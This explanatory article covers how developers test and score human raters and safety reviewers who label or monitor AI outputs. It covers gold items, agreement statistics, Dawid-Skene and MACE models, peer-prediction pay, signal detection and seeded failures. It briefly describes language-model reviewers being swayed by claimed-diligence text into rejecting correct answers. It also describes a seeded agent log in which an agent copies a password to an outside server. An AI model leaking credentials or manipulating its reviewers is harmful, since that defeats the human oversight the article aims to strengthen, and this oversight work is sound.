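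Instructed checks might work less well because they can conflict with the rater's task. One check told raters, whose task was to choose the safer answer, to select an answer that explained how to hurt a former partner on social media. A conscientious rater could have taken the instruction as part of the user's message, ignored it, and failed the check by choosing the safer answer.

The experiment also used only easy questions. The test items were the two pairs with the highest reward-model certainty, and certainty was at least 90% for the other seven. Almost anyone who reads such pairs carefully will get them right, so they test attention much better than skill. To find out whether a rater can spot subtle errors in legal arguments, a developer has to include such errors in the test, with answers that lawyers have confirmed.

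### Damaged copies

A translation has no single correct score out of 100, so it is hard to write ordinary gold items for raters who score translations. Machine translation researchers have long used a different test, in which they damage a copy of a translation and put both versions in the rater's queue, some distance apart. The rater should score the damaged copy lower.

In *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality*, Ul Haq, Castilho and Graham (2025) used a version of this method that Yvette Graham and others had developed in the 2010s. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk scored English translations of German text by moving a slider from 0 to 100. Each task contained 100 translations, about 20 of which tested the worker. Some of these were copies in which the researchers had replaced words at random, and others were exact repeats. Workers couldn't go back and change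 an earlier score.

The repeats show how much a worker's scores vary when nothing has changed. In the following invented example, each number is the first score minus the second, for five damaged pairs and five repeated ones:

| Rater | Original minus damaged copy | First score minus repeat |
|---|---|---|
| A | 35, 22, 48, 15, 30 (average 30) | 4, −6, 10, −2, 8 (average 2.8) |
| B | 5, −8, 12, 3, 20 (average 6.4) | 9, −4, 2, −10, 15 (average 2.4) |

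The simplest paired test counts how often a rater scored the damaged copy lower than its original. Rater A did so in all five pairs, which a rater who couldn't tell the difference would do by chance 1 time in 32. Rater B did so in four of the five pairs, and a rater who couldn't tell the difference would do at least that well 6 times in 32.

Ul Haq and colleagues used the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which also takes the repeats into account. It ranks a rater's ten differences from smallest to largest. If she can't tell damaged copies from exact ones, the five damaged pairs are equally likely to occupy any of the 252 possible sets of five places. Rater A's damaged pairs occupy places 6 to 10, the highest possible set, so her p-value, the probability of a result at least this good by chance, is 1/252, or 0.004. Rater B's damaged pairs come 2nd, 5th, 6th, 8th and 10th, which adds up to 31. Since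 69 of the 252 sets add up to 31 or more, her p-value is 69/252, or 0.27.

At the usual threshold of 0.05, A passes and B fails. Ten pairs are too few to rule out that B is somewhat sensitive to the damage, but her scores don't yet provide good evidence that she is.

This test can exclude most raters. Only 42 of the 225 workers who read the translations passed, and only 48 of the 242 who listened to them in a synthetic voice. The researchers kept about 4,600 of the readers' 23,300 judgements. Six years earlier, in *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation* (2019), half of the 13,214 judgements came from workers who passed a similar check on the same platform. The difference could come from the workers or from the details of the task, so a developer shouldn't assume that any particular share of its raters will fail.

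Passing did not make someone a good judge of translation either. The workers who passed in 2025 ranked a human translation last, below every machine system, whether they read the translations or listened to them. They scored each translation by comparing it with a reference version, and Ul Haq and colleagues think they preferred literal wording to a good translation phrased differently. These workers had shown that they noticed when random words were swapped into a sentence, which is much easier than recognising that a free translation is better than a literal one.

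Professional translators and crowd workers can judge the same translations very differently. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), professionals marked the individual errors in each translation and found human translations much better than machine ones. Crowd workers' scores correlated poorly with the professionals' scores and ranked the systems quite differently. Many automatic measures agreed more closely with the professionals than the crowd workers did.

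What the test measures depends on how badly the answer is damaged. For *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018), researchers randomly shuffled the words of one option, except for the first and last tenth. Anyone who reads the result will notice the damage, so the test catches people who aren't reading. A developer that rates health advice could take a good answer and change the paracetamol limit from 4 grams to 8. Only a rater who knows the limit or looks it up will mark that copy down. (Seeded safety failures apply a similar idea to reviewers.) With either kind of damage, someone should confirm that the damaged copy is worse, since randomly replacing a word in a clumsy answer might make no difference or even improve it.

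### Wrong answers, easy items and recognised tests

Mistakes in the official answers lower good raters' scores the most. If 5 of 50 two-option gold items have the wrong answer recorded, a rater who gets every item right will score 90%. One who is right 90% of the time will match the recorded answers on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of items, so she would fail if the pass mark were 85%. A rater who tosses a coin scores 50% with or without the mistakes. The mistakes therefore make careful and careless raters harder to tell apart, and can make the most knowledgeable rater appear to need training.

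When a rater challenges a gold item, someone other than the person who wrote the answer should check it. If the answer turns out to be wrong, the developer should correct all affected scores, including those of raters who didn't complain.

Gold items also tend to be easier than real work, partly because of the precautions that make them reliable. Requiring three experts to agree removes the items they disagree on, which are often the hard ones. Selecting the items a reward model is most certain about has the same effect. Some tests are easy from the start. *Milimili. Collecting Parallel Data via Crowdsourcing* (2023), which describes a project to collect translations, calls its exam for workers who checked other people's translations "fairly easy". The workers had to sort ten sentence pairs into correct and incorrect ones. Of the five incorrect pairs, two were translations of different sentences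 and one was in the wrong language.

A rater's score on gold items can be much higher than her accuracy on real work. Suppose she is right on 98% of easy items and 70% of hard ones, and hard items make up 40% of her real work. If all the gold items are easy, she will score 98%, but her true accuracy is 0.6 × 98% + 0.4 × 70%, or about 87%. The developer can get a better estimate by including hard items in proportion to their share of the work. Experts will need longer to agree on the answers to those, and may have to discuss them or consult sources. If they still can't agree on an item, it has no known answer and doesn't belong in the test.

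Raters may also learn to recognise gold items. A rater who does can take care over those and rush the rest, keeping her score high while her real work gets worse. Liu and colleagues warn that a small set of gold items is especially vulnerable to this. Regularly drawing new gold items from the current queue makes them harder to recognise. But the developer can't tell from a gold score alone whether a rater treats gold items like any others, so it also needs experts to re-check a random sample of her ordinary work.

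## Scoring raters when no answer is known

Gold items test a rater only on questions that someone has already answered. To check the rest of the rater's work, the developer has to compare the labels with a colleague's, an expert's, or the rater's own earlier labels. Each comparison misses some kinds of bad work.

### Agreement and chance

Suppose two raters read the same 100 outputs and each flags 5 as harmful, with only 1 output flagged by both. Each rater then flags 4 that the other doesn't, and neither flags the remaining 91. They agree on 92% of the outputs, but mainly because neither flags most of them. Of the nine outputs that at least one rater thinks harmful, they agree on only one.

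Cohen's kappa compares their agreement with what they would have reached by placing their flags at random:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Two raters who each flag 5% of outputs at random would both flag an output with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 and both pass it with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. The sum of these gives a p_e of 0.905, so kappa is 0.015 / 0.095, or about 0.16.

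If each rater had flagged 50 outputs and they had still agreed on 92, p_e would be 0.5 and kappa would be 0.84. Kappas from two queues are therefore hard to compare when failures are much rarer in one.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement, and D_e is how often two labels drawn at random from everyone's pooled labels would differ. In the example, D_o is 8%. The pool has 10 flags among 200 labels, so D_e is about 9.5% and alpha is also about 0.16. Alpha's advantage is that it works with any number of raters, even if some skipped items, and on a 7-point scale it can treat a gap between 1 and 7 as worse than a gap between 6 and 7.

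A developer can score a rater by averaging her kappa with each colleague who labelled the same items. In *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013) tested how well such averages identify accurate raters. They used three sets of Amazon Mechanical Turk labels for items that experts had also labelled. In one set, workers chose which sense of a word a text used, and nearly all of them correctly gave the same few labels. Average kappa in that set had a correlation of only 0.13 with workers' true accuracy, while plain agreement had a correlation of 0.81. When one label dominates, kappa attributes too much of the agreement to chance.

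Plain agreement can also mislead when a label is rare. A rater who flagged nothing, without reading any of the outputs, would agree with either of the two raters above on 95 outputs, more than they agree with each other, but her kappa would be 0. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about people who always give the most common answer. A developer looking for rare failures should therefore check the four counts (both flagged, only the first rater flagged, only the second, neither) before trusting either plain agreement or kappa.

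Neither measure shows which rater is right about the eight outputs they dispute. Removing raters for low agreement is also self-confirming. As Hovy and colleagues point out, dropping the rater who agrees least always raises average agreement, even if her labels are good and she honestly disagrees, and the developer can't tell from the scores when to stop.

### Estimating the answers and the errors together

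If a developer knew the true labels, it could count each rater's errors. If it knew how often each rater made each kind of error, it could weight their votes and work out most of the true labels. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate both the labels and the error rates when neither is known. The paper was about medical records, where several observers may record different things about the same patient.

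The method works as follows:

1. Guess the true label of each item, usually by majority vote.
2. Use these guesses to estimate an error table for each rater, showing how often she gives each label when the true label is, say, "harmful".
3. Use the error tables, and how common each label is, to calculate the probability of each possible true label for every item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, with the probabilities in place of the guesses, until the numbers stop changing.

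Ready-made software does this. The manual page for one version, Toloka's *crowdkit.aggregation.classification.dawid skene.DawidSkene*, describes the same alternation between labels and error tables.

In this invented example, raters A, B and C each label ten outputs as harmful (H) or safe (S). The table groups outputs that got the same combination of votes.

| Votes of A, B, C | Number of outputs | Majority label | Chance of harm, round 1 | Chance of harm, round 2 |
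|---|---|---|---|---|
| H, H, H | 1 | harmful | 98% | 96% |
| H, H, S | 2 | harmful | 88% | 88% |
| H, S, H | 2 | harmful | 88% | 88% |
| H, S, S | 1 | safe | 56% | 67% |
| S, H, S | 1 | safe | 0% | 0% |
| S, S, H | 1 | safe | 0% | 0% |
| S, S, S | 2 | safe | 0% | 0% |

The majority vote labels five outputs harmful and five safe. By that standard, A flagged all five harmful outputs and one safe one, for a sensitivity of 100% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. B and C each flagged three harmful outputs and one safe one, for a sensitivity of 60% and the same false-alarm rate.

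If the output that only A flagged is harmful, the probability of these three votes is 1 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If it is safe, the probability is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.128. Harmful and safe outputs are equally common so far, so the chance that this one is harmful is 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.128) = 56%. A's vote outweighs those of B and C because they often miss harm and A hasn't missed any yet.

In the second round, the disputed output counts as 0.56 of a harmful output and 0.44 of a safe one, and the other outputs are divided in the same way according to their own probabilities. A's false-alarm rate falls to 19%. B and C now have a sensitivity of 54% and a false-alarm rate of 25%, so their votes count for less, and the chance that the disputed output is harmful rises to 67%.

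If the rounds continue for long enough, the calculation ends with A being right about everything, a conclusion that ten outputs can't support. The zeros in the table have a similar cause. A has no recorded misses, so the calculation treats a "safe" label from A as proof that the output is safe. Programs often add a small amount to every count to prevent this, but the real remedy is more data. Dawid and Skene call their procedure "slow but sure". It will find a set of error rates that fits the labels well, but the labels themselves may still be misleading.

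An error table is more useful than a single score because it shows what kind of mistake a rater makes. Rater B misses harmful outputs more often than it flags safe ones, so B needs practice at recognising harm. Another rater with the same overall accuracy might need to flag fewer safe outputs.

### What MACE changes

Hovy and colleagues wanted to find spammers, the raters who answer without judging the item. Their model, MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation), replaces the full error table with two things: the probability θ that a rater judges an item at all, and a habit that she falls back on when she doesn't. The habit is a fixed set of probabilities, such as "safe" every time or each label equally often, and it doesn't depend on the item. When she does judge an item, the model assumes that she gives the true label:

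P(label) = θ × (1 if the label is true, otherwise 0) + (1 − θ) × P(label under her habit)

A rater with θ = 0.7 knows the true label 70% of the time. If she clicks "safe" the rest of the time, she will label every safe output correctly and catch 70% of the harmful ones. If she tosses a coin instead, she will be right 85% of the time on both kinds. Like Dawid and Skene's method, the program alternates between estimating the true labels and estimating how each rater behaves, so it needs no answer key.

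Hovy and colleagues acknowledge that real raters make mistakes even when they try, but they assume otherwise because this leaves far fewer numbers to estimate. With five possible labels, a full error table has 20 free numbers per rater, while MACE has 5. The difference matters when a rater has labelled only a few dozen items, because a model with many free numbers can fit coincidences in so little data.

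They compared each score with the workers' true accuracy on the three tasks. The correlations were:

| Score | Does one sentence follow from another? | Which event came first? | Which sense of a word? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agreement | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Average kappa | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.13 |
| MACE, basic version | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| MACE with a prior assumption about raters | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

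The last row adds the assumption that most people either nearly always try or hardly ever do. This assumption made little difference on the first two tasks but doubled the correlation on the word-sense task, which had only 34 workers, almost all of them accurate. This version pushes scores towards the extremes, so a developer should be careful with it if most of their raters try but sometimes get tired.

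MACE improved the labels much less than it improved the raters' scores. Majority voting gave the right answer on 90%, 93% and 99% of items in the three tasks, compared with 93%, 94% and 99% for MACE. For a developer with several labels per item, the main reason to use such a model is to learn about the raters.

### When most raters share a mistake

Both models assume that raters make mistakes independently, given the true label. Suppose five raters compare 100 pairs of answers. The longer answer is better in 80 pairs and the shorter one in 20. Four raters always pick the longer answer, and the fifth reads every answer and is always right.

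The majority vote picks the longer answer every time. In step 2, Dawid and Skene's method therefore scores the four raters who always pick it as 100% accurate and the careful rater as 80% accurate. In step 3, the four apparently perfect raters agree on every pair, so the labels don't change and the calculation stops with the only good rater ranked last.

MACE fails in the same way. It can detect a rater who always clicks on the first answer, because that habit produces the same label every time. But a rater who always picks the longer answer clicks "first" on some pairs and "second" on others, and these labels match the majority's, so MACE can't distinguish the habit from good judgement.

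The two models also treat the majority opinion as the truth when raters genuinely disagree. In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) simulated 150 raters, a fifth of whom belonged to a minority that disagreed with the rest on some items. As the share of disputed items grew, both models still recovered the majority's labels but got more of the minority's wrong. MACE's scores had an average correlation of 0.58 with the raters' true competence, well below the correlation Hovy and colleagues had found on tasks with right answers.

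Known answers can correct a shared mistake. MACE lets the developer set the labels of some items in advance, and ten gold pairs in which the shorter answer is better would expose all four raters in the example. But to choose those pairs, the developer has to suspect already that the raters favor longer answers. Ten gold pairs chosen at random would probably include only two in which the shorter answer is better.

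### Expert checks and repeated items

An expert who re-judges some of a rater's work brings a standard from outside the pool. How many items she has to check depends mostly on how clear-cut they are. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues worked this out with their coin-toss model of effort, writing η (eta) for the probability that a rater judges an item carefully. Her chance of agreeing with the expert is

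P(agreement with expert) = (1 + cη) / 2.

The number c measures how clear the items are to both the rater and the expert. If a careful rater would prefer the first answer with probability p, and the expert with probability p_e, then c is the average of 4(p − ½)(p_e − ½). On a pair where both probabilities are 90%, c is 0.64, and a rater who is always careful will agree with the expert 82% of the time. On a pair where both are 60%, c is 0.04 and she will agree 52% of the time. Random guessing would produce agreement 50% of the time, so checking such a pair gives almost no information about her.

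Liu and colleagues calculated the smallest number of checks per rater that could reliably separate careful raters from less careful ones on real preference data. The minimum was 100 to 500 for PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, and far lower for Skywork because most of its pairs have an obvious winner. These are best-case figures because they assume a test built with prior knowledge of how likely people are to prefer each answer. The researchers had to estimate those probabilities from preference models and recorded scores.

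Even in the best case, assessing raters this way is expensive. If a rater labels 1,000 pairs a week and the developer assesses her weekly, an expert would have to relabel a large share of those pairs. Liu and colleagues remark that a company able to afford this could hire the experts to do the labelling instead, but it would then need a way to assess the experts.

Their alternative is to show the rater some of her own items again. If she tossed a coin, she will match her earlier answer half the time. If she was careful, she will match it unless she is honestly inconsistent, which the model represents as a probability δ (delta) that even a careful rater guesses. Her self-consistency is then

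P(same answer twice) = ½ + η(1 − δ) / 2.

This formula doesn't depend on how clear the items are. Repeats give the developer more information per item than expert checks whenever 1 − δ is greater than c.

To see how much this can matter, suppose a developer wants to tell a rater who is careful 80% of the time from one who is always careful, with a 5% risk of error each way. If the two raters match the reference with probabilities p₀ and p₁, the number of items needed is approximately

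n = [1.645 × (√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]².

The following table applies this to some illustrative values of c and δ:

| Check | Match rate if careful 80% of the time | Match rate if always careful | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, mixed items (c = 0.3) | 62% | 65% | about 2,800 |
| Repeats, steady rater (δ = 0.1) | 86% | 95% | about 107 |
| Expert, clear items only (c = 0.81) | 82% | 91% | about 190 |
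| Repeats, unsteady rater (δ = 0.5) | 70% | 75% | about 860 |

In the first two rows, repeats need about 26 times fewer items than expert checks, and they use the rater's time instead of the expert's. The expert's 2,800 checks would cover almost three weeks of the rater's output. The last two rows show that this advantage depends on the items and the rater. An expert who checks only clear items needs fewer than 200, but she learns nothing about how the rater handles hard ones. If a careful rater often changes her mind, repeats also require many items.

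Liu and colleagues expect δ to be small, since a careful person should know her own preferences, but they didn't measure it. They tested the method on 10,000 sets of answers simulated from the formula, so the results show what the model implies, not how people behave. The inconsistent ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues found in PRISM are a reason to doubt that δ is small. If a rater prefers one answer in a pair only 75% of the time, she will make the same choice on a repeat only 62.5% of the time, however carefully she reads. So unclear items may raise δ, which would make repeats less informative after all.

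A self-consistency score also can't distinguish carelessness from honest inconsistency. A score of 86% fits both a rater who is careful 80% of the time with δ = 0.1 and one who is always careful with δ = 0.28 equally well. Before treating 86% as a sign of low effort, a developer would need to know how consistent careful people are on the same items, which they could estimate, for example, by giving the repeated items to a few trusted colleagues.

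The formula also assumes that a rater who was careful the first time is careful the second time. If attention instead varies independently between showings, a rater who is careful 80% of the time is careful on both showings only 64% of the time. She would then match herself on 79% of repeats, and a developer using the formula with δ = 0.1 would conclude that she is careful 64% of the time.

Memory, by contrast, raises the score. If the same rater would match herself on 86% of repeats without remembering any, but remembers three items in ten and copies her old answers, she will match herself on 90% and appear to be careful 89% of the time. Waiting longer before repeating an item and mixing the repeats with plenty of new work should both help.

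The most serious limit of repeats is that a rater can be consistent and still be wrong. A rater who always picks the longer answer will match herself on every repeat and get a perfect score without reading either answer. Swapping the order of the two answers won't reveal the habit, because she will still pick the longer one. To catch it, the developer could pad a good answer with useless sentences and see whether she now prefers it, or have an expert check pairs in which the shorter answer is clearly better. Repeats are therefore best used to catch lapses of attention, which doesn't take an expert, so that the expert can spend her limited time checking whether the rater is applying the right standard.

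### Paying for agreement without rewarding conformity

A rater whose pay depends on agreeing with others has a reason to change her answers. Economists have designed payment schemes, known as peer prediction, that are meant to make honest answers the most profitable even when nobody knows the correct answer.

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) gives an example about product reviews that applies equally well to a chatbot's answers. Suppose half the answers are good and half are poor, and a careful rater likes a good answer 85% of the time and a poor one 45% of the time. When she dislikes an answer, there is still a 54% chance that the next rater will like it. If the company pays her for matching the next rater, she can expect to earn more by lying and saying she liked it.

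Under peer prediction, the company uses her report to forecast the next rater's report, and pays her according to how good the forecast turns out to be. If she reports a dislike, the forecast is a 54% chance that the next rater will like the answer. If she reports that she liked it, the forecast is 71%. Her score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what the next rater actually said. Her expected score is

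0.54 × ln 0.54 + 0.46 × ln 0.46 = −0.69

if she is honest, and

0.54 × ln 0.71 + 0.46 × ln 0.29 = −0.75

if she lies. If the company pays $10 plus ten times the score, honesty earns her about $3.10 and the lie about $2.50. She doesn't have to do the calculation herself, but she does have to trust that the company does it properly.

The scheme works only if the company knows the probabilities in advance and each rater expects the others to be honest. If everyone likes every answer, the forecast is always 71% and always comes true, so each rater scores ln 0.71 = −0.34 and earns about $6.60 without reading anything.

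Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, removed this reward for laziness. Their scheme pays a rater for agreeing with a colleague on an item, minus the agreement expected from how often each of them uses each label on other items. This payment is the numerator of the kappa formula, and the company can calculate it without knowing any probabilities in advance.

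With the same numbers, two honest raters each like 65% of answers and agree on 62.5% of them. Blind agreement at those rates would be 0.65² + 0.35² = 54.5%, so over 100 answers they are each paid for 8. Two raters who like everything agree on all 100, but the deduction is also 100, so they are paid nothing. A rater also loses money if she lies about a single answer. Saying she liked an answer that she disliked makes her more likely to match her colleague on it, but it also raises the share of answers she appears to like, and the larger deduction on other answers outweighs her gain.

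Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that if everyone works hard and reports honestly, no rater can gain by doing otherwise, and that no other stable arrangement pays raters more. The proof assumes that a rater who makes no effort can only guess independently of the item. But a rater can compare the lengths of two answers with almost no effort, and a judgment based on length does depend on the item.

Suppose raters compare pairs in which the better answer comes first half the time, and so does the longer one. Two honest raters who are each right 90% of the time agree on 82 pairs out of 100. They would agree on 50 by chance, so the scheme pays them for the other 32. Two raters who always pick the longer answer agree on all 100, so it pays them for 50. The scheme therefore pays raters more for picking the longer answer than for judging which answer is better, and they could fall into this habit without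 agreeing to cheat.

Dasgupta and Ghosh offer a partial defence. In their model, if every item has even a small chance of also going to a trusted rater who reports honestly, hard and honest work becomes essentially the only stable outcome. Comparison with an expert would also help against the habit of picking the longer answer. If the longer answer is better in 80 of the 100 pairs and raters are compared with an expert who is always right, a rater who picks by length is paid for 30 and a rater who is right 90% of the time is paid for 40. But a small chance of being compared with the expert wouldn't be enough here. If only one comparison in ten is with the expert and the rest are with other people who pick by length, a rater who picks by length still earns 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 30 = 48. If the better rater's mistakes fall evenly across the pairs, she agrees with those colleagues on 74 of them and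 earns 0.9 × 24 + 0.1 × 40, or about 26. Even if all ten of her mistakes fell on pairs where the shorter answer is better, she would earn only 40.

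## Testing reviewers who look for rare safety failures

Agreement, expert checks and repeated items work best when most items test the reviewer's judgment. Most conversations or agent logs in a safety reviewer's queue are harmless, so a reviewer can pass them correctly without reading them. If real failures make up 0.5% of the queue, a reviewer who passes everything is 99.5% accurate.

In this invented example, two reviewers who do read their cases each go through 1,000 of them, five of which are real failures:

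| Reviewer | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Failures caught | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 0% | 0% | 0 of 5 | 0 | 99.5% |
| Reviewer A | 80% | 5% | 4 of 5 | about 50 | 94.9% |
| Reviewer B | 60% | 1% | 3 of 5 | about 10 | 98.8% |

Of the three reviewers, those that catch more failures have lower accuracy. Almost all the cases are harmless, so a few false alarms lower a reviewer's accuracy more than missing every failure does.

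Sensitivity and the false-alarm rate avoid this problem, but five failures are too few to measure sensitivity well. Reviewer B's 60% has a 95% interval of about 23% to 88%, which is roughly the range of true rates that fit the result. The developer also has to know which five cases were failures, so somebody else must already have read all 1,000 carefully.

### Skill and threshold

Reviewer A catches more failures than reviewer B but raises five times as many false alarms. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, helps to explain the difference. It assumes that failures look more suspicious to a reviewer than harmless cases do, on average, and that she flags every case above some threshold of suspicion. Two numbers describe her:

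d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] / 2

The hit rate is her sensitivity. The function z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, with 50% at zero. The first number, d' ("d prime"), measures how well she can tell failures from harmless cases, and is 0 if she can't. The second, c, is her threshold for flagging a case, often called the criterion. At c = 0, her miss rate equals her false-alarm rate, and a higher c means she requires more evidence.

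For reviewer A, z(80%) is 0.842 and z(5%) is −1.645, so d' is 2.49 and c is 0.40. For reviewer B, z(60%) is 0.253 and z(1%) is −2.326, so d' is 2.58 and c is 1.04. They are about equally skilled, but B has a much higher threshold for flagging. With A's threshold, B would catch 81% of failures and flag just under 5% of harmless cases. She needs new instructions about what to flag more than she needs new skills.

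Reviewer C also catches 60% of failures but flags 20% of harmless cases, so her d' is only 1.10. If she lowered her threshold enough to catch 80% of failures, she would flag 40% of harmless cases, so she does need training or different work.

The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, so the theory can't determine it. Per 1,000 cases, reviewer A catches one more failure than B and raises 40 more false alarms. A's threshold is better if missing one failure is worse than checking 40 harmless cases. The developer should decide whether it is and explain the decision to reviewers, who will otherwise each guess for themselves.

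The calculation assumes that suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for failures and harmless cases, which may be only roughly true. It also fails at 0% and 100%, where z is infinite. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) handled perfect scores by subtracting half a case, so that 20 hits out of 20 count as 97.5%.

In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply signal detection theory to people who oversee AI. They cover unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones, and point out that someone must first choose a standard of fairness. Without one, nobody can say whether a flag on a rejected job application was a hit or a false alarm.

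A reviewer's threshold can also depend on the kind of help she gets. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people judge whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some worked alone, while others saw recommendations from GPT-4 that were right 70% of the time. Accuracy and d' did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw recommendations had thresholds 0.19 to 0.34 lower than people who worked alone. People who got tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation had thresholds close to those of the unaided group.

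Benk and Miller conclude that experts are just as susceptible as novices, because people who knew more about the task had a higher d' but their threshold was no different. That doesn't directly compare how far experts and novices shifted, and the participants were members of the public solving word puzzles, not safety reviewers. Still, if reviewers will see an automatic filter's verdict at work, a developer should test them with that verdict on the screen.

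Language models that review other models' work have thresholds too. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked five models to check restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. The models caught over 99% of the planted errors. But some recommendations came with an account of how carefully an assistant had supposedly checked them. As these accounts grew more detailed, the share of correct recommendations that the most susceptible model rejected rose from 58% to 96%. That model would have scored almost perfectly on a test made up only of errors.

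### How rarity changes a reviewer

People miss a larger share of failures when failures are rare, which researchers call the prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a visual search study by Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. The effect matters in medicine because, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, North American breast screening finds only about three or four cancers per 1,000 women.

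Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out whether rarity makes people less skilled at detecting a target or more reluctant to report one. Each compared a condition in which 40–60% of images had a target with one in which 1–30% did. People's thresholds for reporting a target were on average 1.8 standard deviations higher in the rare condition (95% interval 1.46 to 2.14). Their ability to tell images with a target from those without, measured by d', didn't differ reliably. How far thresholds moved didn't clearly differ between professionals and novices.

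The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest shifts, which often means that studies with weak results went unpublished. The researchers also couldn't get usable data for more than half of the eligible comparisons. But almost any shift in this direction would affect how a developer should test reviewers. Suppose reviewer A takes an entrance exam in which half the cases are failures, and she catches 80% of the failures and wrongly flags 5% of the other cases. If her threshold then rises from 0.40 to 1.04 in a real queue where failures are rare, she will catch only 58% of them. The exam would greatly overestimate how many failures she catches at work, even though it measured her skill correctly.

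In these experiments people searched images, and reading an AI's conversations may be different. When people sort items into categories without being told whether they are right, they can make the opposite error. Caruso and colleagues describe studies in which people widened a category as examples of it became rarer. If a chatbot improves and hateful answers become scarce, its reviewers might similarly start to flag answers that are merely rude. A developer therefore has to measure what its reviewers do in a realistic queue, rather than assume that rarity makes them too lenient.

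### Seeded cases

Airports have a similar problem, since a screener may never see a real bomb. Many use threat image projection, which adds pre-recorded images of guns, knives or bombs to the X-ray images of real bags. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, this makes threats more common, gives screeners feedback they would otherwise rarely get, and measures their performance.

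A developer can seed its own review queue with known failures. It can reuse old failures, or take a real agent log and insert a line in which the agent copies a password to an outside server. Nearly all the seeds can be failures, unlike ordinary gold items, because the queue already contains plenty of harmless cases.

If the developer adds 50 seeded failures to the 1,000 cases and a reviewer catches 40, her sensitivity on the seeds is 80%, with a 95% interval of about 67% to 89%. That interval is much narrower than five failures could give. To estimate her false-alarm rate, a second person checks the ordinary cases she flagged. The developer can treat the ordinary cases she passed as harmless, since only a handful of them could be failures. The developer should also keep a list of the seeds so that nobody reports one as a real incident.

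Seeding can change the behaviour it measures. Those 50 seeds raise the prevalence of failures from 0.5% to 5.2%, and if the reviewer responds by lowering her threshold for flagging a response, she will catch a larger share of failures. A developer that seeds the queue for one week a year will then overestimate her sensitivity in the other 51. Seeding at a constant rate avoids this, because the reviewer always works under the same conditions as the test. In this example, she reads about 5% more as a result.

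The evidence is mixed on whether seeding also counteracts the prevalence effect. Wolfe's team tried seven remedies, including slower responses and pairs of searchers working together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that helped was interrupting the work with short bursts in which targets were common and people got feedback. It also increased false alarms, as a lower threshold would. In radiology, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting catch trials (known test cases) did not improve sensitivity over double screening.

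Having two reviewers read each case can be a good alternative. If two people like reviewer B read every case independently and the developer follows up every case that either one flags, together they will catch 1 − 0.4² = 84% of failures and flag about 2% of harmless cases. The gain will be smaller in practice because real reviewers tend to miss the same difficult cases.

In the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined, thresholds rose further when people got feedback after every case. When failures are rare, most such feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so reviewers may learn to expect nothing. Telling reviewers only about the seeds they missed should avoid this, but it can also make them report too much. In one mammography experiment that the researchers describe, exaggerated feedback about misses made people too ready to report cancer.

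Like gold items, seeds can inflate a reviewer's score if they are too easy or she learns to recognise them. Seeds copied from known failures can't show whether she would notice a new kind of failure. A developer should score easy and difficult seeds separately, and add harmless cases that look alarming, such as an agent deleting files because the user asked it to.

### Weak reviewers and tasks beyond any reviewer

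A low score on seeded cases doesn't show that the reviewer is weak, because the failures might be too hard for anyone in her position. To find out, a developer can give the same seeds to her colleagues and to an expert with no time limit. In this invented example, there are 20 seeds of each kind:

| Seeded failure | One reviewer | Her colleagues, on average | Expert with no time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
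| A threat in plain words | 10 | 18 | 20 |
| A subtle bug in a long program | 4 | 5 | 17 |
| An action missing from the log | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reviewer needs help with threats, which her colleagues usually catch. She does about as well as they do on bugs, so replacing her with one of them would achieve little. More time might help reviewers catch bugs, and the developer can test this by giving a few ordinary reviewers as much time as the expert had. If they still miss the bugs, the work needs programmers or better tools. No reviewer can catch an action that the log doesn't record, so the developer has to fix the log.

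Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) make similar distinctions in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight. They ask whether overseers have the right information, can notice the relevant signs in it, and interpret those signs correctly. They also warn that people are bad at long periods of passive monitoring, that productivity targets can reward accepting AI outputs quickly, and that real-time oversight may not be feasible for some complex systems. Under such conditions, a reviewer can be formally responsible for preventing a failure without being to blame for it.

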